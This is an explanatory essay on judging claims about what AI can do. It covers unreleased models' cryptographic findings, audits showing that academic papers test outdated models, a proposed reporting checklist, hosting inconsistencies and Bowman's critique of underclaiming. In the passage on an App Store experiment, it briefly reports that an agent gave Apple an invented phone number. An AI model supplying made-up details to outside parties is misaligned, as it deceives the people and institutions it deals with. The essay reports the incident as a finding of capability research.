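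Both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. This is some further evidence, since they would be unlikely to take on that expense unless they believed the weakness was real. Together, the evidence supports the claim that by December 2026, researchers working with unreleased models had found at least one real weakness in cryptography then in use. It cannot show how long the work took, what it cost or whether the models could do it again.

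### Results that anyone can check

A company can publish a model's results while keeping the model private. In July, when Mythos was still restricted, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. Outsiders can easily check an attack on a signature scheme if they have the code, because they can run it and see whether it forges a signature.

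Mathematical proofs can be even better evidence. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so readers don't have to trust the author, human or machine. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means, because the program would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem.

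Outsiders can assess an unreleased model's results once they are published, as they did with Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. An internal model had produced the results. Anthropic released the papers on 30 November with machine-checked proofs, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). A panel of cryptographers soon concluded, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), that the new attack did not break the US standards. Outside cryptographers cannot make a similar judgement about the weaknesses announced on 5 December until someone publishes the details.

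But even a correct proof is evidence of only one success. Suppose a model solves one kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. A company that makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and a proof checker can pick out the correct answer automatically. Someone who asks the same model once has a 0.1% chance. Readers would need to know how many attempts failed and how much help experts gave to estimate how reliable the model is.

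Results like these are also a poor guide to the products people use, which run on other models with smaller computing budgets. In cryptography, the difference between these results and what the products do may even grow, because both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. A chatbot's refusal to look for a weakness in a cipher reflects the product's rules, so a subscriber learns very little from it about what the company's best model can do.

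### Proposals for examiners' access

Fortune (2026) reported that a US executive order of 2 June told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. After the Fable episode, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power. It also wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

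A scheme tied to releases could miss the models that Axios described, because a model that is never released would never trigger a test. Examiners could instead test internal models at regular intervals. They could publish each score with the budget and number of attempts, and with a public model's score on the same test, as AISI did when it compared Mythos with GPT-5.5. Outsiders could then try the public model themselves and use it as a reference point.

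OpenAI objects to making the process used for Sol permanent because it keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer systems. New models arrive so often that a 30-day wait could take up much of a model's time at the frontier. This objection is weaker for internal models, because examiners could test them while the company's staff kept using them.

Security is a harder problem, because each new examiner is another person who could leak a dangerous method or lose control of an account. Testing on the developer's own computers would reduce the risk, but the developer would control what the examiners saw. The public may also have to take an examiner's conclusions on trust, as with METR's redacted assessment of research at Anthropic. Having two institutes test the same model independently would help, but would double the number of people with access.

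Governments may deny foreign institutes any access to models. The June order barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Read literally, it would have applied to AISI's British staff, who had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

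## Academic papers: testing old models and writing about "AI"

Academic researchers can test any model on sale, though not unreleased ones, yet most of their papers report on models that were behind the best public one. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor published in May 2026 and revised in September, found that the typical paper tests a model nearly a generation old, and that about half of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general. The audit is good evidence that papers lag behind and leave out important settings, but its estimate of the lag depends heavily on assumptions.

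### How the audit selected and read papers

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a free index of academic work, for titles containing terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Claude". After removing duplicates and non-English papers, they had 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026. They kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. These covered medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a mixed group of other subjects.

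The audit used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese language model set to its highest reasoning effort, for most of the reading. The model used each paper's title and abstract to check whether the paper qualified and to record which models the researchers had tested, which settings they reported and whether their conclusion was about particular models or about AI in general. It also searched the full text of the 4,766 papers for which the audit had a readable copy.

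To check this work, the two researchers independently coded a sample of 450 papers. They agreed well on whether a conclusion was about AI in general, but they agreed only 72% of the time on which model was a paper's main one, below the standard they had set in advance. They had planned to stop and revise the procedure in that case, but they carried on. They later replaced judgement with a fixed rule that the best model in a paper counts as its main one. This rule is generous to the papers because it usually picks the model closest to the frontier.

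The search probably found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas where the researchers checked. The papers it missed seemed to use models at least as old as those in the papers it found, so a wider search would probably not have made the gap smaller.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The audit measures how far behind a model was using the ECI, which combines benchmark results into one score. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, much as an examiner could work out which questions are hard from who answers them correctly. A good result on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

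Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete in METR's tests. At that rate, a ten-point gap corresponds to tasks about four times as long.

A single score can hide a model's particular strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software alone Fable leads by 167 to 164. The ECI also cannot show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the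 highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor calculate:

gap = ECI of the best public model on the date of the test − ECI of the best model in the paper

If researchers test only Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a day when GPT-5 is the best public model, the gap is 150 − 130 = 20 points. If they had also tested GPT-5, the gap would be zero, even if most of the paper was about Claude.

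Few papers give the date of their tests. Where it is missing, the audit assumes the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the day the model came out if that was later.

### Delay, weaker siblings and missing settings

A paper can fall behind because better models have come out since the one it tested. Researchers can also choose a weaker model from the same family, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o is available. And if they don't report the settings, readers can't tell whether the model was tested fairly. Gringras and Salahshoor track these three problems separately rather than combining them into one score.

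Their evidence on siblings is the weakest. They count a better sibling only if it is from the same family as the tested model, came out within 90 days of it and was available at the time of the test. In the 4,014 papers that had such a sibling, it was ahead of the tested model by a median of 12.63 points. The calculation leaves out every paper without a better sibling, so this figure could not have been negative.

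The median also depends on a one-day difference in GPT-4's release date. In 2,588 of those papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are exactly 90 days apart in the audit's data. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which would put the pair outside the limit and lower the median to 8.54. On a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, the median is zero.

### What the audit found

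| Measure | Result | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap to the best public model | 10.45 points | 12,668 |
| Change in the gap | 4.07 points wider each year | 12,242 |
| Abstracts with a conclusion about AI in general | 52.5% | 18,565 |
| Abstracts that say whether reasoning was on, where the model had a reasoning mode | 2.2% | 1,044 |
| Full texts that say so | 21.2% | 524 |
| Full texts that give the date of the test | 18.4% | 4,757 |
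| Full texts that report every relevant setting | 1.2% | 3,052 |

A gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About 17% of papers tested the best public model of the time, while a quarter tested models at least 16.7 points behind it. The median gap was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education.

The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period and the gap grew by 4.07 points a year, so the models tested in papers must have improved by roughly eight points a year. The gap narrowed before it widened, with a median of 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. Many researchers had probably moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 by 2024, before a series of better models overtook it. The yearly figure of 4.07 averages over this fall and rise, so it is a poor basis for predicting the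 gap in 2027.

The 52.5% for class-level claims is an estimate, corrected for the extracting model's mistakes. DeepSeek flagged about 42% of abstracts. In the sample that people had also coded, it caught about 76% of class-level claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. A simple version of the correction gives nearly the same answer:

(42 − 5) ÷ (76 − 5) ≈ 52%

The share is 50% or 59%, depending on which of the two human coders one trusts. Such wording is common in either case, and the odds of finding it in an abstract rose by about 23% a year. But the audit treats a conclusion based on ten leading models the same as one based on a single small model, so the 52.5% measures how often researchers write about AI in general, not how often their evidence is too narrow to support general claims.

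The 2.2% figure for reasoning mode comes from abstracts, which have room for few technical details. Full texts are a fairer test, but almost four in five still didn't say whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of full texts about models that could use tools said whether the model had any. Researchers described their prompts much more often (72%).

Gringras and Salahshoor also count papers that fail three tests at once, though the result depends mostly on how they define failure. A paper fails all three if its best model is at least 12 points behind, it neglects or omits an important setting, and its abstract generalises about AI without comparing the model with people. In the fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9% of papers failed all three. The share rises to 36.8% if either the missing comparison or the general wording is enough to fail the third test. If a paper must instead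 neglect all of reasoning, tools and surrounding software to fail the settings test, only one paper in 9,434 fails all three.

### How much the gap depends on assumptions

The audit's results depend partly on two assumptions. It had to use an assumed test date for about 94% of the papers behind its median gap. Where researchers wrote only "ChatGPT", it had to use an assumed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023.

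| Assumption | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Tests took place 180 days before publication (the main result) | 10.45 |
| Tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state a date | 3.52 |
| Papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version left out | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model it offered on any plan at the time | 2.21 |

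An earlier test date gives a smaller gap because the frontier was lower then. Many studies surely take longer than 180 days to appear. The British medical trial took 16 months, so assuming 180 days would overstate how outdated its models were when the researchers used them.

The 746 papers that state a date avoid this problem, and their median of 3.52 is the best direct measurement. These papers may not be typical, though, because researchers who record dates may also take more care over which model they test, and medical papers give dates far more often than coding papers do. For someone reading a new paper, the figure for the day of publication may matter most, because it compares the tested model with what the reader could use. That gap is about 15 points, whether it comes from slow publishing or a poor choice of model.

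The guess about "ChatGPT" makes some gaps too large. In 189 papers, the full text named the model that the abstract had left out. The true gap was smaller than the audit's estimate in 119 of them and the same in the other 70. Correcting the model for these papers left the overall median at 10.45, but they are a small share of the 1,897 papers with this problem. The most favourable guess lowers the median to 2.21, but it makes some gaps too small because many researchers used free or older versions.

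The median gap stayed above zero under every assumption and when the researchers used two other indexes of capability. This supports the claim that most papers test models behind the frontier. The size of the gap is much less certain, and could plausibly be anywhere from about two to 15 points.

### Whether old models explain negative findings

The audit found no sign that sceptical papers tended to use weaker models, so it doesn't support the idea that outdated tests account for much of the academic pessimism about AI. Papers with negative conclusions used models 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, with a plausible range from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away.

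Testing an old model can matter more when the finding is negative. If an old model could do a task, a newer one usually can too, but a failure may disappear with the next release. The audit cannot show how often failures disappear, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any paper's test on a newer model. They write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Repeating even 100 negative studies with current models would show how many of those failures had disappeared.

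An old model can also be the right one to test if people still use it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests made in late 2025 to open models, which anyone can download or host, and found that older versions kept getting requests after newer ones came out. The researchers, who work for a company that sells access to such models, suggest that businesses may stay with a version they have already tested. A paper on an old model can be useful to those businesses if it names the model.

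### Slow research or a choice of old models

In medical research, it is hard to separate publishing delays from the choice of model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026. They found that the average time between the release of the newest model a paper named and the paper's publication grew from about four months to 18.

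Some of this growth was automatic, since a model keeps ageing once its developer stops updating it. If researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months. By moving to newer models, they avoided a little over half of the ageing.

Randomised trials, usually the strongest evidence in medicine, tested older models than any other kind of experiment. After allowing for publication date, their models were typically about 14 months older than those in other experimental studies. But among papers on model families that developers were still updating, trials were no further behind than other studies. The difference arose because 62% of the trials that named a model used a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly researchers' choice of model, not the time trials take.

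That conclusion is doubtful. A trial that starts with a current model and takes two years is more likely to end after the model has been discontinued, so slow research can produce the same pattern as a poor choice of model. The method also seems to treat a paper as having used the latest version of any model family it names, which would hide delays among families still in development. Like the *Frontier Lag* audit, it groups papers that name only "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, though by 2025 ChatGPT ran on newer models. Only 22 trials named a family that was still in development, too few to rule out an effect of delay.

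Such trials are rare in any case. A review by Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 19 prospective randomised trials among 4,609 evaluations of language models in medicine. About two-thirds of the models in those evaluations came from OpenAI, so a doctor who wants strong evidence about a current model from another company will find very little.

### The coding example

Gringras and Salahshoor use the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified to illustrate how a series of poor choices could combine to lower a score. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% at maximum reasoning, then worsen nine features of the test in turn, multiplying the score by a fraction each time. The remaining scores in this table follow from these fractions.

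| Feature made worse | Change of model in the same step | Fraction kept | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 80.8% |
| Reasoning | Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 | 0.90 | 72.7% |
| Size of model | Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 64.0% |
| Surrounding software | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 33.9% |
| Tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o | 0.69 | 23.4% |
| Five other features | Estimated from other tests | About 0.42 together | 9.9% |

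The final 9.9%, about an eighth of the starting score, is an estimate rather than a test result. Only the fractions for reasoning, size and surrounding software come from measurements on this benchmark. The researchers estimated the other six from the closest public comparisons they could find.

Even the three measured steps don't isolate the features they are named after. The step for reasoning replaces Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4, so some of the loss comes from using a worse model. The step for surrounding software removes 47% of the score, but it also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.5. When Epoch AI changed the software but not the model, GPT-5's score on this benchmark changed by no more than 11%. Much of the 47% loss may therefore have little to do with software.

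Multiplying the fractions also treats the features as independent, which is a simplification. For instance, a model without tools may gain nothing from better software for using them. Measuring the losses properly would require testing the settings on the same model, both separately and in combination.

### Why a model's name does not settle what researchers tested

Researchers often use open models through hosting companies. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B the same mathematics exam through 11 hosted services, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores of 93.3% at six of them, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which offers compressed versions of models.

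Azure's low score came from old software that ran the model at medium effort when high was requested. After Microsoft fixed the software, Azure also scored 93.3%. Researchers who used the faulty service could have reported the model and its reasoning setting in good faith and still been wrong about what they had tested.

Later tests found smaller but similar differences. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services offering the same GPT-OSS model. Scores ranged from 80.5% to 86.2% on a coding benchmark and from 41.5% to 51.0% on the mathematics exam. Six of the services stored the model's numbers less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run, and scored about nine points lower on the exam than the others. The exact size of the differences is uncertain because the paper gives the largest gap on the exam as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another.

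Their best exam score is also more than 40 points below the 93.3% that Artificial Analysis recorded for the same model on the same exam. Different settings, such as reasoning effort, probably explain the gap. If so, test settings can affect scores much more than the choice of host.

Some hosts also cut answers short or return errors that a careless evaluator would count as failures. Epoch AI found that hosts did noticeably worse with a newly released model than with an established one, so researchers who try hardest to test the newest models are the most likely to run into these faults. Scores can also depend on how a program connects to a model. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

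The problem is older than these models. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) examined 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Some services' answers differed more from those of Meta's original model than a different model's answers would have.

Developers of open models have begun to publish tests that hosts can use to check that they are running the models correctly. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, traced many strange benchmark results to incorrect settings chosen by hosts or users. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company then found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts'. Its full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two powerful servers, which is manageable for a hosting company but not for most academics.

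A developer's own service can also have faults. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three faults had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent requests to the wrong type of server and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Readers can't tell whether such a fault might have affected a paper's results unless the paper gives the dates of its tests.

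### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, to make papers say what they tested. The current version has 13 items.

| Item | What researchers report | What it helps readers judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact version of the model, as the provider names it | Which of the many models called "ChatGPT" they tested |
| 2 | The provider and how they reached the model | Whether the host or app could have affected the answers |
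| 3 | The dates of the tests | What the frontier was and whether the service had known faults |
| 4 | Where the model stands in its family, and why they chose it | Whether a stronger sibling was available |
| 5 | Whether the claim is about the frontier, a product in use or one tier of model | Whether the model suits the claim |
| 6 | What they compared the model with, including versions | Whether a score of 70% is good or bad for the task |
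| 7 | Whether reasoning was on | Whether the model could work through the problem |
| 8 | The reasoning effort or budget | How long it could work |
| 9 | Tools and access to documents | Whether it could search, calculate or run code |
| 10 | The surrounding software and the number of exchanges | Whether it could act in steps and correct itself |
| 11 | The approach to prompting | Whether better instructions might have helped |
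| 12 | Settings for randomness and the number of attempts per question | How much the result could vary by chance |
| 13 | Whether the conclusion fits the evidence, with caveats suited to a positive or negative result | How far the finding applies |

They suggest that journals reject a paper before review if it omits item 1, item 5 or, where it applies, item 7. Most researchers could cover all three in about two sentences. A study of GPT-5.4 mini would fail item 5 if the researchers presented its results as showing what frontier AI can do, but it could pass if they said they were testing a model that organisations use because it is cheap.

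The template for journals and the separate document that explains the checklist instead make items 1 and 3 the grounds for rejection. The researchers acknowledge the conflict but have not resolved it. There is a good case for including the date, because it takes only a few words and its absence from most papers made the audit's own estimate so uncertain.

The checklist would make outdated tests easier to recognise, but not less common. A paper could report all 13 items and still test a three-year-old model. Some academics may use older models because they are cheap or free, so Gringras and Salahshoor also want research funders to pay for access to frontier models. A researcher could also report the wrong setting without knowing it, as anyone who asked Azure for high reasoning effort and got medium would have done.

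### Medical reporting standards and the prospects for adoption

Medicine has several reporting standards for AI, most for particular kinds of study. CONSORT-AI covers clinical trials, SPIRIT-AI covers the plans for them, DECIDE-AI covers early tests of decision-support tools in clinics, and STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. TRIPOD-LLM, which has 19 main items and 50 smaller ones, grew out of a standard for prediction models. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of these fits the most common kind of paper, in which researchers give an existing chatbot a set of questions and score the answers. They would like the existing standards to adopt the items in their checklist, VERSIO-AI, so that it is used separately only for papers that no other standard covers.

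Bin Tareaf and colleagues think medicine needs enforcement more than new rules. They note that CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART already require researchers to identify the model. Yet only half of the randomised trials that named a model family specified the version used, against 83% of studies that compared models. The count relies on titles and abstracts, so some trials may have given the version elsewhere. Half is still a poor result, given that trials have had a reporting standard for AI since 2020, and a new checklist would probably change little unless journals enforced it.

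Researchers also tend to report the easiest items. Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), whose results Gringras and Salahshoor summarise, checked 159 medical papers in leading journals against another checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM. Almost all (96.9%) gave the model's version, but only about half gave the date of the test or the exact prompt, and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access, so a reader often could not have repeated the test.

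VERSIO-AI is still a proposal, and no journal or funder appears to have adopted it. The researchers opened the current version to 60 days of public comment. They list six papers that already meet it within a limited scope, and have built a free online tool, FrontierLag, that estimates how far behind the frontier a paper was.

Reporting was already improving without the checklist. The share of full texts that reported every relevant setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026. In medicine, the share of papers with enough detail to identify the model rose from 38% to 74% over roughly the same period. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028 but warn that a change by then would not by itself show that the checklist caused it.

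## How to word a claim about what AI can do

Journalists, politicians and salespeople, like researchers, draw one kind of conclusion from another kind of evidence. Few of them will ever fill in a checklist like VERSIO-AI, but they can still work out what kind of claim they are making and what evidence it needs.

### The evidence each kind of claim needs

| Kind of claim | What supports it | What counts against it |
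|---|---|---|
| Best-case claim | A success that other people can repeat, reported with the settings, cost and number of attempts | Repeated failures by people who tried hard to make the system succeed |
| Typical-use claim | Results from a sample of the versions, languages and questions that people use | Different results from a better or more recent sample |
| Outcome claim | A comparison between people who have the system and people who don't | A fair comparison that finds a different effect |
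| Class-level claim that AI cannot do something | An argument that applies to every system | One system that can do it |

Someone testing a best-case claim can choose the strongest system, spend freely and help it past obstacles unrelated to the task. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe such a test in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. They asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed unplanned help once, when it couldn't find its login details, and it gave Apple an invented phone number. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had approved it.

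This shows that an agent could publish an app with very little help, but one success doesn't show how often it would succeed. If a system succeeds in all of n independent attempts, we can rule out only success rates below 0.05^(1/n) at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is 5% after one attempt, 55% after five and 74% after ten. By the same arithmetic, the success rate could still be as high as 95% after one failure and 26% after ten failures in a row. Someone who has watched a chatbot fail once has therefore learned little about what it can do, even with the same settings.

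For a claim about typical use, the choice of test questions matters as much as their number. If 60% of an office's requests to a chatbot are for editing, a test of factual questions leaves out most of what the office uses it for. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* describes a review which found that most benchmarks used by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba cover tasks that are easy to score, such as coding, and neglect more collaborative ones, such as editing and formatting.

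An average score also may not show how reliable a system is. A score of 90% might mean that the system always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten, so users can learn to avoid the tenth. Or it might mean that the system fails one time in ten at every task. Someone who uses it once a day would then have a 41% chance of at least one failure in a five-day week (1 − 0.9⁵). Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others have proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). They say that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their accuracy.

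A claim about AI's effect on outcomes needs evidence from people using it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between better AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products. They argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods, and that the only sure way to find out whether a product is useful is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test scores partly reflected doctors' own diagnoses.

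Claims about adoption also need their own evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The number of users therefore can't support a claim about how much work AI does.

A claim that AI cannot do something is easy to refute and hard to support. No number of failed tests can establish it, because the next system might succeed. An argument about all possible systems could, but only if it addresses the ability in question. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Other researchers cited this argument as though it predicted how well such a system would translate or answer questions. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts the argument under some definitions of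 "meaning" but points out that it doesn't predict performance on those tasks.

Predictions about AI in general are more useful when people can check them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections. They name a task and a comparison group, so a forecasting tournament could test it. The prediction would be easier to judge if they had also said how large a lead would count as meaningful and what period the prediction covers.

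### The argument for narrower wording

The argument for naming the system behind a claim has three premises:

1. When people read that "AI" can or can't do something, they take this to mean the AI of today.
2. The system that someone tested often differs from today's AI in age, size or settings.
3. These differences can change the result.

If all three are true, a conclusion about "AI" that doesn't name the system can mislead readers even when every number is correct.

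The premise about readers is plausible but untested. Gringras and Salahshoor define their measure by what "a reasonable reader today" would take a paper to be about, but they did not survey any readers. Readers may also have different systems in mind from one another, as the heavy users and the free-chatbot users did in Karpathy's account. If so, writers have more reason to name the system, because they can't rely on readers to guess it.

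There is much better evidence that the tested system often differs, and some of it predates the *Frontier Lag* audit. In 2021 Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, randomly sampled ten conference papers that analysed language models. None covered a model released since the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018.

Bowman also shows that the difference can matter. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Researchers could have tested DeBERTa with almost the same software. Other findings would also hold for a newer model, so a general conclusion might be true, but readers couldn't know that from a test of the old model alone.

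### Bowman's case against underclaiming

Bowman called it "underclaiming" when researchers imply that the best systems are less capable than they are. One of his examples starts with a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added misleading text to the passages in a reading test. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test but 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a newer model scored 89 and 69 on the same two tests. Yet a prize-winning paper from 2020 cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

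To build some tests, researchers ask people to write questions until a particular model gets one wrong, then keep only the questions it failed. That model will score zero on the finished test, however good it is. Such a test can help researchers find weaknesses, but that model's score doesn't measure how often it fails.

Bowman therefore proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much less capable than the best models in its field, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. These details fit in a sentence or two, and they would have shown readers of the 2020 paper that its evidence was outdated.

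Bowman thought underclaiming was dangerous as well as inaccurate. Critics might tell a company not to use a biased hiring tool because the tool doesn't understand language. If the company has seen the tool do the job, it may also ignore their accurate warning about bias. Underclaiming also makes it harder to persuade governments to prepare for more capable systems. Bowman supports the point about credibility with reasoning and gives no data on how companies react.

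Bowman presented underclaiming largely as an overreaction to hype. Other researchers who read a draft agreed with his examples but doubted this explanation. They said academics also underclaim in fields without any hype, often because a weak existing method makes their own new one look better. One reader cited Delphi, a system for moral judgements. Its developers reported that it scored 91% and that GPT-3 scored 52%, about the same as guessing. When they gave GPT-3 better instructions and a few examples, it scored about 84%. Other academics may copy an old description of a result without checking whether it is still true.

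Bowman largely accepted these points and said he would adjust the framing, but the version he published in May 2022 still links underclaiming to hype. The remedy for underclaiming depends on its cause. If researchers gain from making older methods look weak, having reviewers check that those methods were tested fairly will achieve more than asking researchers to be careful.

### "You used the wrong model"

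Bowman's rule could give AI's defenders an excuse for every failure. A newer model has usually come out or soon will, so whenever a critic reports a failure, a defender can reply that the critic used the wrong model. The reply takes seconds, but repeating the test may take weeks. By then there may be another new model, so a critic who retests every time may never reach a conclusion.

In *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must*, the programmer Glyph (2026) tells readers not to suggest that he "just" use a better model, a newer version, an agent or a cleverer prompt. Someone who was told in 2024, 2025 and 2026 that the latest model had fixed everything has good reason to doubt the next such claim.

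Putting a date on the claim solves part of the problem. "In early 2025, AI tools slowed down 16 experienced developers" remains true however good later tools become, whereas "AI slows programmers down" can become false without anyone noticing. Dates also keep critics who were right from looking wrong once the tools improve. When Karpathy wrote that programming agents "basically didn't work" before December 2025, he was in effect agreeing with people who had said so that summer. Anyone who told them then that agents already worked well was wrong, even though agents later improved.

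The two sides can also agree on a threshold before the test. A critic might say that a chatbot must get 95 of 100 tax questions right to count as reliable. The defender then names the model, plan and settings, and both agree to accept the result. The defender can't blame his settings if the chatbot gets 80 right, and the critic can't decide afterwards that the questions were too easy if it gets 97. They can repeat the test with a new model in a year, using new questions of the same difficulty in case it was trained on the old ones. A critic can't do any of this with a restricted model such as Mythos.

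Glyph also objects that impressive demonstrations miss the point. He thinks generative AI probably reduces productivity on average, and compares a striking success to a photograph of a slot machine paying out a jackpot, which wouldn't show that gamblers make money.

Some arithmetic shows when he would be right. Suppose that a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and that asking an AI agent to do it and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the user notices and does the task by hand. With a success rate of p, the average time is

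20 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes.

At a success rate of 25%, the average is 65 minutes, so the user loses time overall despite having plenty of successes to show people. At 50%, the average is 50 minutes, and the user saves time even though the agent fails half the time. The break-even point is one success in three, and neither a demonstration nor a collection of failures can show whether someone's success rate is above it.

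But an agent's success rate, unlike a slot machine's odds, changes with each new model and with the tasks its user chooses. Glyph published his rules on 4 January 2026, so most of the experience behind them must predate the improvement Karpathy noticed in December. Glyph's point about averages is still correct, but his estimate of the average should be reported with its date.

### Testing the products people use

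A health service that wants to know whether chatbots give its patients dangerous advice needs to test the ones they use. A better score from a $200 plan wouldn't help, because a system can't mislead patients who never use it. The broadcasters made a similar argument for testing free versions on news questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally in their guide that AI's benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

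This is a strong defence of testing ordinary products. People who study harm to the public should usually make typical-use claims, as long as they don't present them as findings about the limits of AI. "The chatbot that most of our patients use gave unsafe advice in 12 of 100 cases in June" is more useful to a health service than "AI gives unsafe medical advice", because the service then knows which product to warn people about.

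The best systems still matter to people who never use them. An attacker with a powerful model can break into a hospital whose staff use only a free chatbot. Ordinary products may also be able to do next year what only the best systems can do today. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their experiment a month before publishing it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. They could not have given Apple this warning if they had tested only what the average phone owner could do with a chatbot.

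Given Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, we therefore can't conclude from a new capability that people are benefiting from it, or from slow adoption that the capability is missing. They expect social change to be gradual even if AI keeps improving quickly, so they were surprised when disappointment with GPT-5 won them supporters. A weak product launch is little evidence for their view that organisations change slowly.

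### Cost and paired tests

Many researchers can't afford to test the best system, and long tasks can be especially expensive. Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have its agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that if grants don't cover access to leading models, a few rich laboratories with close ties to industry may produce most of the evidence about those models. Accepting only tests of the best system as evidence would make this worse.

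A paired test is a cheaper compromise. Researchers give the same questions to the default product and the best one available, then compare the answers question by question. For example, each system might answer 100 questions once.

| | Best system right | Best system wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default right | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Default wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

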